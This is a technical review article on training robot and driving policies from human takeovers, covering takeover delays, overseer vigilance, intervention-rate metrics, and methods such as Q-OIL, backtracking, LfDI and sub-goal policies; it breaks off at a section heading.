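People often had a different solution in mind from the one the learner eventually found. For example, the learner might grasp an object from the left while the overseer kept guiding it to the right side. Either grasp can work, but a policy trained to copy both may do both badly.

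### Using corrections as hints

The team's learning algorithm, also called Q-OIL, therefore uses corrections as hints about where to explore. It is a form of reinforcement learning that adds a small bonus to the reward for every step the overseer controls.

The difficulty is that reinforcement learning passes rewards backwards, so the steps just before a takeover, where the robot was failing, would gain value from the bonuses that follow. In the simulations the bonus was 0.025 per step. Over a 20-step intervention, the discounted bonuses add up to about 0.45, nearly half the reward for completing the task, and the mistake that caused the takeover would get almost all of this credit.

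Q-OIL prevents this by training two *critics*, neural networks that estimate the value of actions:

task critic: Q_task(s, a) ≈ r + γ × Q_task(s′, a′)

optimistic critic: Q_opt(s, a) ≈ r + bonus + γ × Q_task(s′, a′).

Here r is the task reward, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The optimistic critic takes its estimate of future reward from the task critic, which never receives a bonus. A step therefore gets a bonus only if the overseer was in control then. The policy learns to choose actions that the optimistic critic rates highly, with a weak push towards copying the overseer. As interventions become rarer, the bonuses matter less and the task reward dominates.

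In simulation, Q-OIL worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. With a single critic, performance fell as the bonus grew.

When four people supervised two simulated tasks, Q-OIL had higher success rates than the other methods and needed fewer interventions. HG-DAgger was competitive when a simulated overseer gave perfect corrections, so Q-OIL's advantage lies mainly in handling imperfect corrections.

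The team also used Q-OIL to improve a pretrained model that controlled two real robot arms. One task was to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. After 17 takeovers during training, Q-OIL succeeded in half of 30 trials. The strongest alternative, which combined reinforcement learning with imitation, needed 36 takeovers and never completed the task. The comparison appears to rest on one training run for each method.

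### How long a takeover takes

When a driver takes over from an automated car, a slow reaction is more dangerous than a clumsy one. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles about automated cars that ask their drivers to take over. It defines *takeover time* as the time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. One analysis it cites covered 520 cases from the literature and found an average of 2.72 seconds, with study averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Another covered 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers, and Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from its data. The distributions usually have a long tail of drivers who need far more time than average.

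Both averages are longer than the 0.95 seconds the overseer had to act when the car was drifting towards a barrier at half a metre per second. But many of the drivers in these studies were doing something else when the request came, whereas an overseer is supposed to be watching. Takeover times also don't include the time an overseer needs to notice the danger without a request.

Adding an alarm wouldn't necessarily solve this. In road tests reported in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025), two cars alerted the driver to take over only about half a second before leaving their lane.

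Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied a task closer to an overseer's job. They collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers using driver-assistance systems on real roads, and analysed 6,206 of them, leaving out cases where the driver just wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light.

The main safety measure was *time to collision*, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A 20-metre gap closing at 5 metres per second gives a time to collision of 4 seconds. In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of those, the time to collision then fell below its lowest value from the previous five seconds. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system switched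 off. So the danger often keeps growing after the human takes over, because braking takes time to work. Late takeovers also distort the training data.

Wang and Zhou also examined what makes drivers take over. They fitted a model of how people brake after a takeover, then used it to simulate how a person would have driven in the second before the takeover. They compared the two using *looming*, which is the closing speed divided by the gap and rises as a collision gets closer. The odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second were about 20% higher for every 0.01 per second by which the actual looming exceeded the simulated driver's.

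Drivers may therefore also respond to how a situation has developed over a short time, as the overseers in the *Q-OIL* study did, although drivers respond to a growing threat rather than a lack of progress. The evidence for this is modest, since adding the comparison with the simulated driver improved the prediction of takeovers only from 0.756 to 0.765, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

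### Declining vigilance and growing trust

*Vigilance* is the ability to keep watching for rare events, and it tends to fall the longer a person watches. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) reviews the evidence and concludes that drivers of automated cars get worse at detecting critical events over time. It also discusses Hancock's objection that the decline is largely a product of artificial laboratory tasks. The size of the effect varies. In the simulated driving study *Mind the road* (2025), people's responses to hazards slowed slightly over time when the car was partly automated and stayed about the same when they drove themselves, but neither time nor automation had an overall effect.

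A reliable machine also gives people less reason to watch. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (2026) followed 22 people through repeated drives with a partly automated car. Their trust rose a little over the early drives and then levelled off. At the end of the last drive the system failed, and 19 of the 22 intervened only after the car had passed a speed-limit sign too fast. Eight of those 19 came within 1.5 seconds of a collision. Two of the 22 hit an obstacle.

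The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study of drivers using Volvo's Pilot Assist. The drivers were much more likely to check their phones or eat while using the system than when driving unassisted. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, some became more distracted as they got used to it, while others were distracted from the start. The Star's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024) reports that the 29 volunteers were distracted 30% of the time in total.

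A second study covered 14 people who drove more than 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot and received 3,858 warnings to pay attention. They usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the steering wheel. Many learned when to expect the next warning, and some used this to carry on with their distractions. If a company checks its overseers' attention by asking them to press a button at regular intervals, they could easily learn to do the same.

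The consequences can be fatal. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes in which Ford cars under partial automation hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. CNN (2026) reports that neither the drivers nor the cars braked or tried to steer away.

These were ordinary drivers, and one was intoxicated. A trained overseer with short shifts and a clear task should do better, but would still have to watch a machine that seldom needs help.

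### Approving and interrupting software agents

People who supervise software agents face a similar problem. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can be asked to review each action before it runs, much as Saunders and colleagues' overseers did with Atari games. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests were probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show that users were careless.

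In a more informative experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing human approval with an automated check. Still, the decline is what one would expect if people stop reading requests that are nearly always safe.

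With experience, many users stop approving each step and instead step in when something goes wrong. In an earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. Among users with at least 750 sessions, the figure was more than 40%, and the rate at which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%, according to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki. Some of the change may be people adjusting the default settings, according to The Greek Courier's copy of the study.

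### What the intervention rate measures

The rise in interruptions doesn't mean that the agent got worse. The same ambiguity affects robots and cars, where engineers often use a falling intervention rate as evidence that a policy is improving. The number of interventions per hour depends on the overseer as well:

rate = d × h + n × f.

Here d is the number of situations per hour in which the learner needs help, and h is the share of them in which the overseer steps in. Similarly, n is the number of harmless situations that might worry an overseer, and f is the share of them in which the overseer steps in.

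Suppose a car gets into 20 dangerous situations and 100 harmless but odd ones every hour. A nervous new overseer steps in for 95% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the harmless ones, which gives 19 + 20 = 39 interventions an hour. A month later the same overseer trusts the car more and steps in for 80% of the dangerous ones and 2% of the harmless ones, which gives 16 + 2 = 18. The intervention rate has more than halved although the policy hasn't changed, and the overseer now misses four dangerous situations an hour instead of one.

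Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, showed how much overseers differ when the robot's behaviour is the same. They showed 27 people recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnel systems. Each person could intervene once per tunnel system by giving the robot a new destination. Novices intervened significantly earlier than people with more experience, who gave the robot more time to recover on its own. One experienced participant said after intervening that the robot would probably have recovered without help.

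The researchers then simulated what each intervention would have led to. Interventions by experienced and intermediate participants helped the robot explore more of the tunnels than it did alone. Novices' interventions made no significant difference overall, and some made things worse. Yet novices were about as confident as experienced participants, with an average self-rating of 7.0 out of 10 for novices and 6.8 for experienced participants.

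Only five participants counted as experienced, and the statistical test appears to treat each person's four interventions as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The experiment measured when people intervened but not how often. An overseer who steps in sooner will also step in for problems that would have resolved themselves, so novices should intervene more often.

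The intervention rate does not always fall when a policy improves. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's user study, people got no instructions about how often to intervene, and the rate stayed in the same range throughout, even though the robot learned between rounds.

A better way to measure progress is to let each version of the policy drive alone in the same test situations. If that would be too dangerous, several overseers can judge the same recordings, or reviewers can go through the interventions and count only the necessary ones.

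Tests of self-driving cars in California show the problem on a large scale. From 2014, the state required companies to report every *disengagement*, a test in which the safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. The last full year of reports covered more than 9 million miles, but California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) warns that the reports were not designed for comparing companies. A company with cautious safety drivers would report more disengagements than one with relaxed drivers, even if their cars were equally good.

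California's Department of Motor Vehicles dropped the requirement in 2026. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the reports included precautionary and routine interventions and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking instead. These measures still depend partly on the safety driver. A system failure during testing counts only if the driver takes over in response, and a driver who takes over early may prevent hard braking.

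## Late interventions and how training can correct for them

A late takeover can end in a crash. Even when the overseer rescues the car, the delay distorts the recordings that the learner trains on. Bi and colleagues therefore include the delay in their rule for intervening:

executed action at time t = π\*(s_t) if p(s_{t−k\*}, a_{t−k\*}) > 1 − δ, and π(s_t) otherwise.

The overseer at time t responds to what the learner was doing k\* steps earlier. If k\* is 0, this is the threshold rule without delay. Bi and colleagues treat k\* as unknown. It is also constant in the formula, although real reaction times vary a lot from one takeover to the next.

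The simulated car drives at 50 km/h, so with a delay of one second it travels 13.9 metres and the computer records four frames before the overseer turns the wheel. The rule also delays the end of an intervention, because the overseer keeps control for k\* steps after the danger has passed. That does little harm, since it only adds ordinary good driving to the data.

### What the delay does to the data

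Suppose the car drifts to the right at 0.5 metres per second, in a lane that leaves 85 centimetres of space on each side. The overseer sees that something is wrong when the car is 40 centimetres from the centre, and steers left one second later. By then the car is 90 centimetres from the centre and a tyre is over the line. Bi and colleagues show a similar case in seven snapshots from their simulator. The car has already left its lane in the first, and the overseer doesn't take over until the fourth.

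The frames between 40 and 90 centimetres matter most, because a small turn of the wheel there would have prevented the problem. HG-DAgger discards these frames, while methods such as IWR train the policy to imitate them as if they were good driving.

Expert Intervention Learning and Sirius handle the last steps before a takeover separately from the other steps. *OopsieRecover* (2026), a method for correcting vision-language-action models, also treats a fixed number of these steps as evidence of the failing behaviour. If that number covers half a second but the overseer took a full second to react, half of the bad frames are still treated as acceptable. Liu and colleagues based the number in Sirius on their operator's average reaction time, so some bad steps probably stayed in the data whenever the operator was slower than average.

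The corrections all start about 90 centimetres from the centre, a position that a good policy would never reach, so they show how to recover from that position but not how to avoid it. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* points out that the expert then has to keep intervening until some takeovers come early enough to show how to prevent the first error.

The same paper tested whether late corrections harm a policy or act as useful noise that makes it more robust. The test used a simulated humanoid robot that is too hard for a person to control, so a trained program acted as the expert. The researchers trained HG-DAgger on three datasets of equal size that differed in the expert's average delay. The average reward was 4,165 with a low delay, 3,714 with a medium delay and 3,343 with a high delay, a total drop of about 20%. The termination figure, which counts runs that ended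 early, roughly tripled from 2.14 to 6.69. Because the expert and the amount of data were the same each time, this is good evidence that the delay itself lowered performance, at least for a method that only copies corrections.

### Backtracking

Bi and colleagues' remedy is to change the labels on the frames just before the takeover. They call it *backtracking*, and it works as follows:

1. While the learner drives, the computer keeps its last M steps in a queue and drops the oldest step whenever a new one arrives.
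2. When the overseer takes over at time t, the computer looks up the learner's action from M steps earlier, a_{t−M}, and the overseer's first corrective action, a\*_t.
3. It replaces the actions in the queue with values interpolated between these two.
4. It adds the relabelled steps to the training data, along with the overseer's own steps, and empties the queue.

Bi and colleagues give neither the value of M nor the form of the interpolation. The simplest choice is a straight line:

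label for step t − j = a\*_t + (j / M) × (a_{t−M} − a\*_t).

In their simulator, steering runs from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). Suppose M is 4, the drifting car's wheel is straight at 0.0, and the overseer's first action is −0.4.

| Frame | Distance right of centre | Steering at the time | Label after backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| t − 4 | 40 cm | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| t − 3 | 52.5 cm | 0.0 | −0.1 |
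| t − 2 | 65 cm | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| t − 1 | 77.5 cm | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| t | 90 cm | −0.4 (overseer) | −0.4 |

Nobody steered this way, but the labels are reasonable because they increase the steering to the left as the car drifts further to the right. A policy that follows the label at 52.5 centimetres will rarely drift as far as 77.5, and if it does, the stronger label there will help it recover.

The method assumes that the action M steps back was a good one. This is already doubtful in the table, where the car was drifting at 40 centimetres and the label is still "go straight". With a delay of two seconds and the same M, the queue would start well after the mistake, and a bad action would enter the data as a correct one. If M is too large, the computer adds unnecessary steering to frames in which the car was driving well.

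Interpolation also relies on the right action changing gradually. Suppose a van pulls out half a second before the takeover. In the frame just before the van pulls out, the road is clear and the right action is to go straight, but backtracking labels that frame with a slight left turn. The policy would learn to swerve when there is nothing to avoid. Braking has the same problem. In addition, the brake in Bi and colleagues' system is either on or off, so an interpolated value of 0.25 has no meaning unless the designer adds a rule to round it.

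The labels are most dangerous when two actions are both acceptable but their average is not. Suppose the learner is steering right at 0.4 to pass a stationary car, and the overseer decides there is too little room and steers left at −0.4. The average, 0.0, would point the learner straight at the stationary car.

Finally, every label depends on the overseer's first action, which is likely to be abrupt if the takeover is late. If the overseer jerks the wheel to −0.8 instead of −0.4, all the interpolated labels double.

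Bi and colleagues acknowledge that backtracking is a heuristic and leave a more principled version for later work. Their second remedy is to have the policy aim at a state further ahead, which the delay is less likely to have changed. The next section covers this remedy and the results for backtracking.

### How risky are invented labels?

Recent experiments suggest that a policy shouldn't copy invented labels too literally. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (Li, Della Santina and Kober, 2026) fills in missing labels differently from Bi and colleagues. As training goes on, the method runs later versions of the policy on the frames where an earlier version was in control. It keeps their predicted action for a frame only if the later versions agree.

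In one set of simulated tests, every method learned from the same recordings. When the task was to pick up a can, a policy that learned only from complete stretches of correction succeeded 99.8% of the time. When the researchers added the invented labels as exact targets, success fell to 11.9%. On a three-piece assembly task, it fell from 93.3% to 37.6%. The researchers suspect that the policy was reinforcing its own errors, since several versions of it can give the same wrong answer.

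The SeRA method uses the same kind of labels, but the policy only has to choose an action within a region around each new label. The region's radius is the distance between the label and the robot's original action. SeRA succeeded 99.8% of the time on the can task and 98.9% on the assembly task. On a real tomato-picking robot, it succeeded in 80% of 20 trials, compared with 40% for learning only from complete corrections. Part of that gain came from using corrections that covered only part of a planned movement, which raised success to 60% without any invented labels.

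Backtracking's labels come from a person's correction rather than the policy, so they are less likely to reinforce the policy's errors. But they are still exact targets for actions that nobody took. SeRA's rule would turn the label of −0.2 at 65 centimetres in the table above into a range from −0.4 to 0.0. Training on this range would discourage the car from steering right without requiring a precise angle. Bi and colleagues did not try anything like this.

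The same tests included a version of Sirius's approach, which ignores the steps before a takeover and copies the rest of the robot's behaviour. When each method collected its own data, this version did worse on all five tasks than learning only from complete corrections, for example 62.1% against 94.0% on assembly. Reaction delay can't explain the result, because the simulated overseer stepped in as soon as the robot's action differed too much from its own. The version probably did worse because some of the robot's uncorrected actions were still poor, so removing the few seconds before each takeover doesn't guarantee that the rest is worth copying.

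### Going back for a real label

A tabletop robot arm can sometimes return to the point where things went wrong so a person can show it the right action there. In *Genie Centurion* (2025), the robot stores its states from the past three seconds. When the operator presses a button, the robot retraces its movements to an earlier state, and the operator demonstrates the correction from there. This provides a human action at the stage where backtracking has to guess one.

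*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) combines rewinding with a program that detects failures and decides how far back the robot should go. While the robot rewinds, a person puts the objects back in place, which matters when a mistake, such as tipping over a cup of marbles, leaves no correction that can complete the task. On four real tasks, the success rate rose by 25.9% on average over three rounds, more than four times the improvement with Sirius. The two systems differ in other ways, but when Yu and colleagues removed only the rewinding, the policy improved noticeably less.

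Rewinding needs more human work at first, and someone has to restore the scene each time. It is also limited for driving, because no one can put the surrounding traffic back where it was.

### Learning from Delayed Interventions

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, from October 2026, takes a different approach from Bi and colleagues, whom it does not cite. Its method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), estimates how bad each step was by comparing stretches of driving that led to a takeover with stretches that didn't, and it does not generate any made-up actions.

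LfDI assumes that the overseer has an internal cost for each of the learner's actions and adds up these costs over the last w steps. The overseer takes over when

c\*(s_{t−w}, a_{t−w}) + … + c\*(s_t, a_t) > α.

Here c\* is the cost and α is how much error the overseer tolerates. Suppose a drifting car's successive steps cost 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on. An attentive overseer with α = 0.5 takes over at the third step, when the total reaches 0.6. A distracted one with α = 2.5 takes over at the seventh, when the total reaches 2.8.

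The delay in this model depends on the situation. A single very bad action exceeds any threshold at once, so even the distracted overseer responds immediately. In Bi and colleagues' rule, by contrast, the overseer is k\* steps late for every danger, however obvious. Real overseers probably have both kinds of delay, since they wait to see whether a small error will correct itself and also need time to react once they decide to act. LfDI doesn't model this reaction time separately.

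The computer can't observe α, so it asks the overseer. People are bad at estimating exact delays, so LfDI uses only four labels:

| Label | Situation when the overseer took over |
|---|---|
| 1 | A minor mistake, such as a small deviation or slight slowdown |
| 2 | A mistake that would lead to a crash within ten steps, a substantial slowdown, or a missed chance to finish the task |
| 3 | A critical state that will end the run without immediate action |
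| 4 | Too late: the car has crashed, or the overseer can't prevent the run from ending |

The labels describe how serious the situation had become rather than how many seconds had passed, so an overseer can assign them once all the driving is over.

### From labels to a policy

LfDI uses the labels to decide which stretches it can fairly compare. Stretch A must have had a higher total cost than stretch B if A led to a takeover, B didn't, and A's threshold was at least as high as B's. Suppose A led to a takeover at threshold 3 and B passed without one at threshold 1. A's total cost was above 3 and B's was at most 1, so A was worse. If the thresholds were swapped, A's cost would be above 1 and B's at most 3, so either could be worse. Without the labels, the computer would treat every takeover as worse than every quiet stretch, even one in which a distracted overseer had let a serious error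 pass.

A neural network then learns a cost c(s, a) for each step. Training uses the same formula as preference comparisons between clips, with total predicted costs in place of rewards. If some actions in a high-cost stretch also appear in many quiet stretches, training will tend to keep their costs low and assign higher costs to the other actions. This lets LfDI use a long window without giving every action in it a high cost.

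The comparisons alone leave the cost too loosely determined, so a second part of the training fixes its scale. The computer takes one of the overseer's actions, adds a random change ε, and trains the network to predict a cost equal to the size of the change:

expert loss = (c(s, a\* + ε) − ‖ε‖)².

If the overseer steered at −0.4 and the computer changes this to −0.3, the cost should be 0.1. The full loss for the cost function is

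β × comparison loss + expert loss + a penalty on large network weights,

where β sets the importance of the comparisons.

The final policy minimises

c(s, π(s))² + ‖π(s) − a\*‖² + a penalty on large network weights.

The first term applies to every frame, including those just before a takeover, while the second is ordinary behaviour cloning and applies only where the overseer was driving. Suppose that at 65 centimetres the cost function assigns 0.8 to holding the wheel straight and 0.2 to a left steering angle of −0.2. Training then moves the policy towards the left turn. Backtracking might select the same angle, but LfDI selects it because its learned cost is lower. If the overseer took over because a van had just pulled out, the cost function could in principle avoid penalising the policy's actions in the earlier frames, provided the training data included enough comparable stretches without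 a takeover.

### Results on three simulated roads

People supervised a policy that controlled acceleration and steering in a simple two-dimensional driving simulator. To simulate growing trust, the researchers told these overseers to tolerate more error as the policy improved, although some interventions were late even without this instruction. A run counted as terminated if the car hit another vehicle, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

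On the highway, the car had to travel as far as possible in 500 steps. At the roundabout and the intersection, it had to reach the correct exit.

| Method | Highway: distance | Highway: terminated | Roundabout: completed / terminated | Intersection: completed / terminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 928 | 0.34 | 0.72 / 0.24 | 0.51 / 0.40 |
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 0.85 | 0.61 / 0.36 | 0.52 / 0.45 |
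| Expert Intervention Learning | 130 | 1.00 | 0.61 / 0.30 | 0.48 / 0.44 |
| Preference comparisons | 513 | 0.83 | 0.65 / 0.32 | 0.51 / 0.46 |

LfDI did much better than HG-DAgger on the highway, although it drove slightly more slowly. Its advantage was smaller at the roundabout. At the intersection, it completed the task no more often than HG-DAgger, and its termination rate was lower by about one standard deviation. The researchers note that other vehicles in the simulator often crash and block the intersection, which limits how well any policy can do. The highway also had the most training data, with over 2,200 interventions.

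Expert Intervention Learning drove fastest on the highway and failed every time. The researchers attribute this to late takeovers, which lead it to treat dangerous steps as good enough. That may be part of the explanation, but lateness probably wasn't the only problem. In driving tests by Cai and colleagues, an automated expert took over before the car reached the danger, and Expert Intervention Learning still completed only 11% of test runs. The method was also originally tested on a much smaller learning problem.

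The researchers also changed parts of LfDI on the highway to see what mattered:

- When they replaced the overseer's own labels with the thresholds they had asked the overseer to aim for, the termination rate rose from 0.34 to 0.58. Rough labels were therefore still useful, but accurate ones helped a lot.
- Without the expert loss, it rose to 0.99.
- Without additional runs that nobody had supervised, it rose to 0.50.
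- With several cost functions instead of one, it fell to 0.28.

LfDI could learn from the unsupervised runs because any run that terminated automatically got label 4, but HG-DAgger could not use them. A fairer comparison is therefore 0.50 against 0.85, which is still a large improvement. This comparison is also more relevant to real driving, because no one could safely collect data by letting an unsupervised car crash.

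On the humanoid robot, with only 150 late interventions, LfDI earned an average reward of 3,863 and HG-DAgger earned 3,344. LfDI thus recovered over half of the reward that HG-DAgger had lost because of the high delay. But preference comparisons reached 3,739, which isn't clearly worse than LfDI, given standard deviations above 300.

### Forecasting the mistake

All these methods repair the data after a late takeover. The previews that Cai and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues give the overseer can make the takeover itself earlier by showing the danger sooner. They cover the next 1 to 1.5 seconds, which is about equal to the shorter of the two average takeover times in the driving studies but well below the longer one.

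Cai and colleagues' method, Predictive Preference Learning, forecasts the path by assuming that the learner will repeat its present action for ten steps. If the overseer takes over, the computer also uses the forecast for training. It takes the first L predicted states and records in each that the overseer prefers the correction, a⁺, to the learner's action, a⁻. The policy then minimises

−log σ(β × [log π(a⁺ | s̃) − log π(a⁻ | s̃)])

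over the predicted states s̃, together with the usual behaviour cloning loss on the overseer's real actions. The function σ turns any number into a probability, so the loss falls as the policy comes to favour the correction over the rejected action.

This extends a correction forwards in time, while backtracking extends it backwards, and both involve guesses. The training data miss many of the dangerous states if the horizon L is too small, and include states where the correction no longer fits if it is too large. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on the policy's shortfall that includes both errors. In their driving test, performance was best with L at 4, or 0.4 seconds ahead, and eventually declined as L increased.

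How the policy uses these guesses matters as much as it did for SeRA. With an automated expert, the full method completed 81% of test runs, compared with 42% for behaviour cloning on the real corrections alone. When Cai and colleagues told the policy to copy the correction in the predicted states, instead of just preferring it to the rejected action, the rate fell to 36%. The guessed corrections therefore helped when used as comparisons but were slightly harmful when used as exact labels.

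With human overseers, the method completed 76% of test runs after 12 minutes of training, during which the person drove 29% of the time. The next best method completed 46%, with the person driving 49% of the time. Cai and colleagues mostly used the simulator itself to make the forecasts, which isn't possible on a real road. A simple physical model worked almost as well, with 78% success in the test with the automated expert, but it treated all other traffic as stationary, so it couldn't predict that a van was about to pull out.

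Jiang and colleagues avoid guessing about states the robot never reached. While the operator is in control, their computer repeatedly generates the policy's next plan and displays it in the headset. It pairs each rejected plan with the movement the robot made from the same position over the next 1.5 seconds. If the operator likes the displayed plan and returns control to the policy, the computer doesn't count that plan as rejected.

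Policies trained on late corrections sometimes made recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong, because so much of their training data showed recoveries. In 120 successful runs with HG-DAgger, Jiang and colleagues counted 214 such movements after training on late corrections and 21 after training on early ones.

Success rates also depended on the training method. The table shows averages over the four real-robot tasks, with five correction runs per task. The mixed data combined two early runs with three late ones.

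| Training method | Late corrections | Early corrections | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger, which copies the corrections | 37% | 40% | 52% |
| Preference training on rejected and corrected movements | 31% | 54% | 12% |

Preference training benefited greatly from early corrections. HG-DAgger did best with a mixture of early and late corrections, probably because the late ones taught it to recover from bad situations and the early ones taught it to avoid them. It is harder to explain why the same mixture was so bad for preference training. Each average comes from only 100 trials and a single small set of corrections per task, so the exact percentages may not replicate. Still, designers who train a policy to imitate corrections may want to keep some of the late ones.

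## Policies that only react, and learning with sub-goals

Backtracking changes the labels, but a policy trained on them may still choose each action from the current camera image alone. Bi and colleagues treat this as a separate weakness of learning from interventions. To address it, they use a policy that first predicts where the car should be in about a second and then picks the action that leads there.

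### Why copying single actions is short-sighted

Behaviour cloning breaks a drive into pairs of one observation and one action, and the usual loss scores each pair separately. Suppose a driver holds the wheel at −0.1 for a second or two to pass a parked van. The driver does this to move the car a metre further left by the time it reaches the van, but the training data record the angle and not this goal. A policy that steers at −0.05 in those frames has only a small loss, but the car moves about half as far left and may hit the van.

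A policy is *reactive* if it chooses each action from the present observation without representing where it should be later. Such a policy also fits human data badly, because people don't respond instantly to what they see. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) trained policies on 90 simulated robot tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. They predicted a person's action more accurately from the observation 10 steps earlier than from the current one. If people had responded only to the current observation, an older one could not have been more informative. So reaction delay affects ordinary demonstrations as well as takeovers.

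Short corrective clips may make the problem worse, because they show a recovery but not what made it necessary. The weaving of Spencer and colleagues' robot car is an example.

### The two-level policy

Bi and colleagues split the policy in two. The upper level receives the current state s_t and a command c_t, which is to follow the lane, turn left or turn right. It outputs a *sub-goal*, which represents the state the car should reach k steps later. The lower level receives the current state and the sub-goal, and chooses the steering angle and whether to brake:

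ĝ_{t+k} = φ̂(s_t, c_t)

â_t = π(s_t, ĝ_{t+k}).

Here φ̂ is the upper-level network and π the lower-level one. The hats mark predictions.

The state s_t is a list of numbers that an image-recognition network computes to represent the camera image. Such a list is called an *embedding*, and the sub-goal is also an embedding. If the upper level predicted the whole future image instead, it would have to predict details such as moving leaves, which don't affect where the car should go.

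Earlier work used named sub-goals. In *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, Le, Jiang and colleagues (2018) give the example of leaving a building, whose sub-goals are going to the elevator, taking it down and walking out. An expert can quickly check whether the robot completed each one, and then gives detailed labels only for a sub-goal that the robot chose correctly but failed to reach.

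With Bi and colleagues' method, the designer doesn't have to divide driving into named steps, which would be awkward for a continuous task like keeping to a lane. But no one can read an embedding, so if the car steers badly, the overseer can't tell whether it was following a bad sub-goal or failing to follow a good one.

### Using reached states as sub-goals

The overseer supplies actions but never says which state the car should be aiming for. Bi and colleagues get around this by looking at the recording in hindsight. Whatever state the car reached k steps later becomes the sub-goal for the earlier frame:

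g_{t+k} = φ(s_{t+k}),

where φ is a third network that turns a reached state into a sub-goal embedding. The idea comes from Hindsight Experience Replay, a reinforcement learning method from 2017 that treats a state the learner happened to reach as if it had been the goal.

Suppose the car is 80 centimetres right of centre at frame 100, and the overseer steers left. By frame 105, the car is 20 centimetres from centre. With k = 5, the state at frame 105 is the sub-goal for frame 100. The lower level learns to steer left to get from the first state to the second, and the upper level learns to choose the second state as the sub-goal when the car is in the first.

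Labelling sub-goals in hindsight works only if the state reached was worth reaching. That is usually true while the overseer is driving, but if the learner drifts over the line and nobody intervenes for five frames, the position over the line becomes a sub-goal. Short clips also lose a little data. If the later state must come from the same clip, a 22-frame clip has sub-goals for only 17 frames when k is 5.

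### Why direct matching collapses

The obvious way to train the upper level is to minimise the distance between the predicted sub-goal and the reached one:

‖φ̂(s_t, c_t) − φ(s_{t+k})‖.

But training adjusts both networks at once, so they can make this distance zero by always outputting the same list of numbers, such as all zeros. Every prediction is then perfect, but the sub-goal for a left turn is the same as for a straight road, so it gives the lower level no information.

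Bi and colleagues prevent this with a *triplet loss*, which compares the prediction with two states instead of one. The first is the state the car reached k steps later, and the second is a state s_r picked at random from the recordings. The two distances are

d⁺ = ‖φ̂(s_t, c_t) − φ(s_{t+k})‖

d⁻ = ‖φ̂(s_t, c_t) − φ(s_r)‖,

and the loss is

L_triplet = [exp(d⁺) / (exp(d⁺) + exp(d⁻))]².

If both networks output a constant, both distances are zero and the loss is (1/2)² = 0.25. If the prediction is 0.5 away from the reached state and 3 away from the random one, the loss is about 0.006. If the distances are swapped, it is about 0.85. A constant output is therefore no longer the best solution, because the loss gets close to zero only when the prediction is much nearer to the reached state than to the random one.

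The random state is sometimes a poor contrast. On a long straight road, a frame from another minute of the drive may look almost the same as the true later frame, and the loss still pushes their embeddings apart.

### The full objective

For the actions, Bi and colleagues use

L_action = −ln(probability given to the expert's braking choice) + (steering error)².

Suppose the expert steers at −0.4 without braking, while the policy steers at −0.1 and gives braking a probability of 10%. The loss is −ln(0.9) + 0.3², or about 0.11 + 0.09 = 0.20.

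The full objective adds up three terms for each frame:

L_action with the predicted sub-goal + L_action with the reached sub-goal + L_triplet.

The first term trains the two levels to work together, as they must when the car drives alone and no later state is available. The second trains the lower level on real sub-goals while the upper level's predictions are still poor.

When the car drives alone, the upper level gets the same image and command that a reactive policy would, so any advantage of the two-level policy must come from what its networks learned by predicting later states. The two-level policy also computes a new sub-goal for every frame, so it never keeps an earlier one.

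### Reaction delay and the choice of k

Suppose two overseers correct the same drift, one promptly and one a second late. Half a second after the prompt overseer acts, the two cars are in different positions with their wheels at different angles. Three seconds later, both are probably back in the middle of the lane. The late overseer's recording has bad actions in the first second but ends in much the same state. A policy that learns to aim for that state is less affected by the delay than one that copies the actions.

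Bi and colleagues state two assumptions behind this. The first is that the reaction delay doesn't change the state reached k steps later, which is more plausible when k is large because the car has had time to return to its proper path. The second is that the lower level's task is easier to learn than the full driving task, which is more plausible when k is small. If the sub-goal is only one frame ahead, the shift between the two images almost determines the steering angle, whereas many steering sequences could lead to a sub-goal 50 metres ahead.

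### The CARLA experiment

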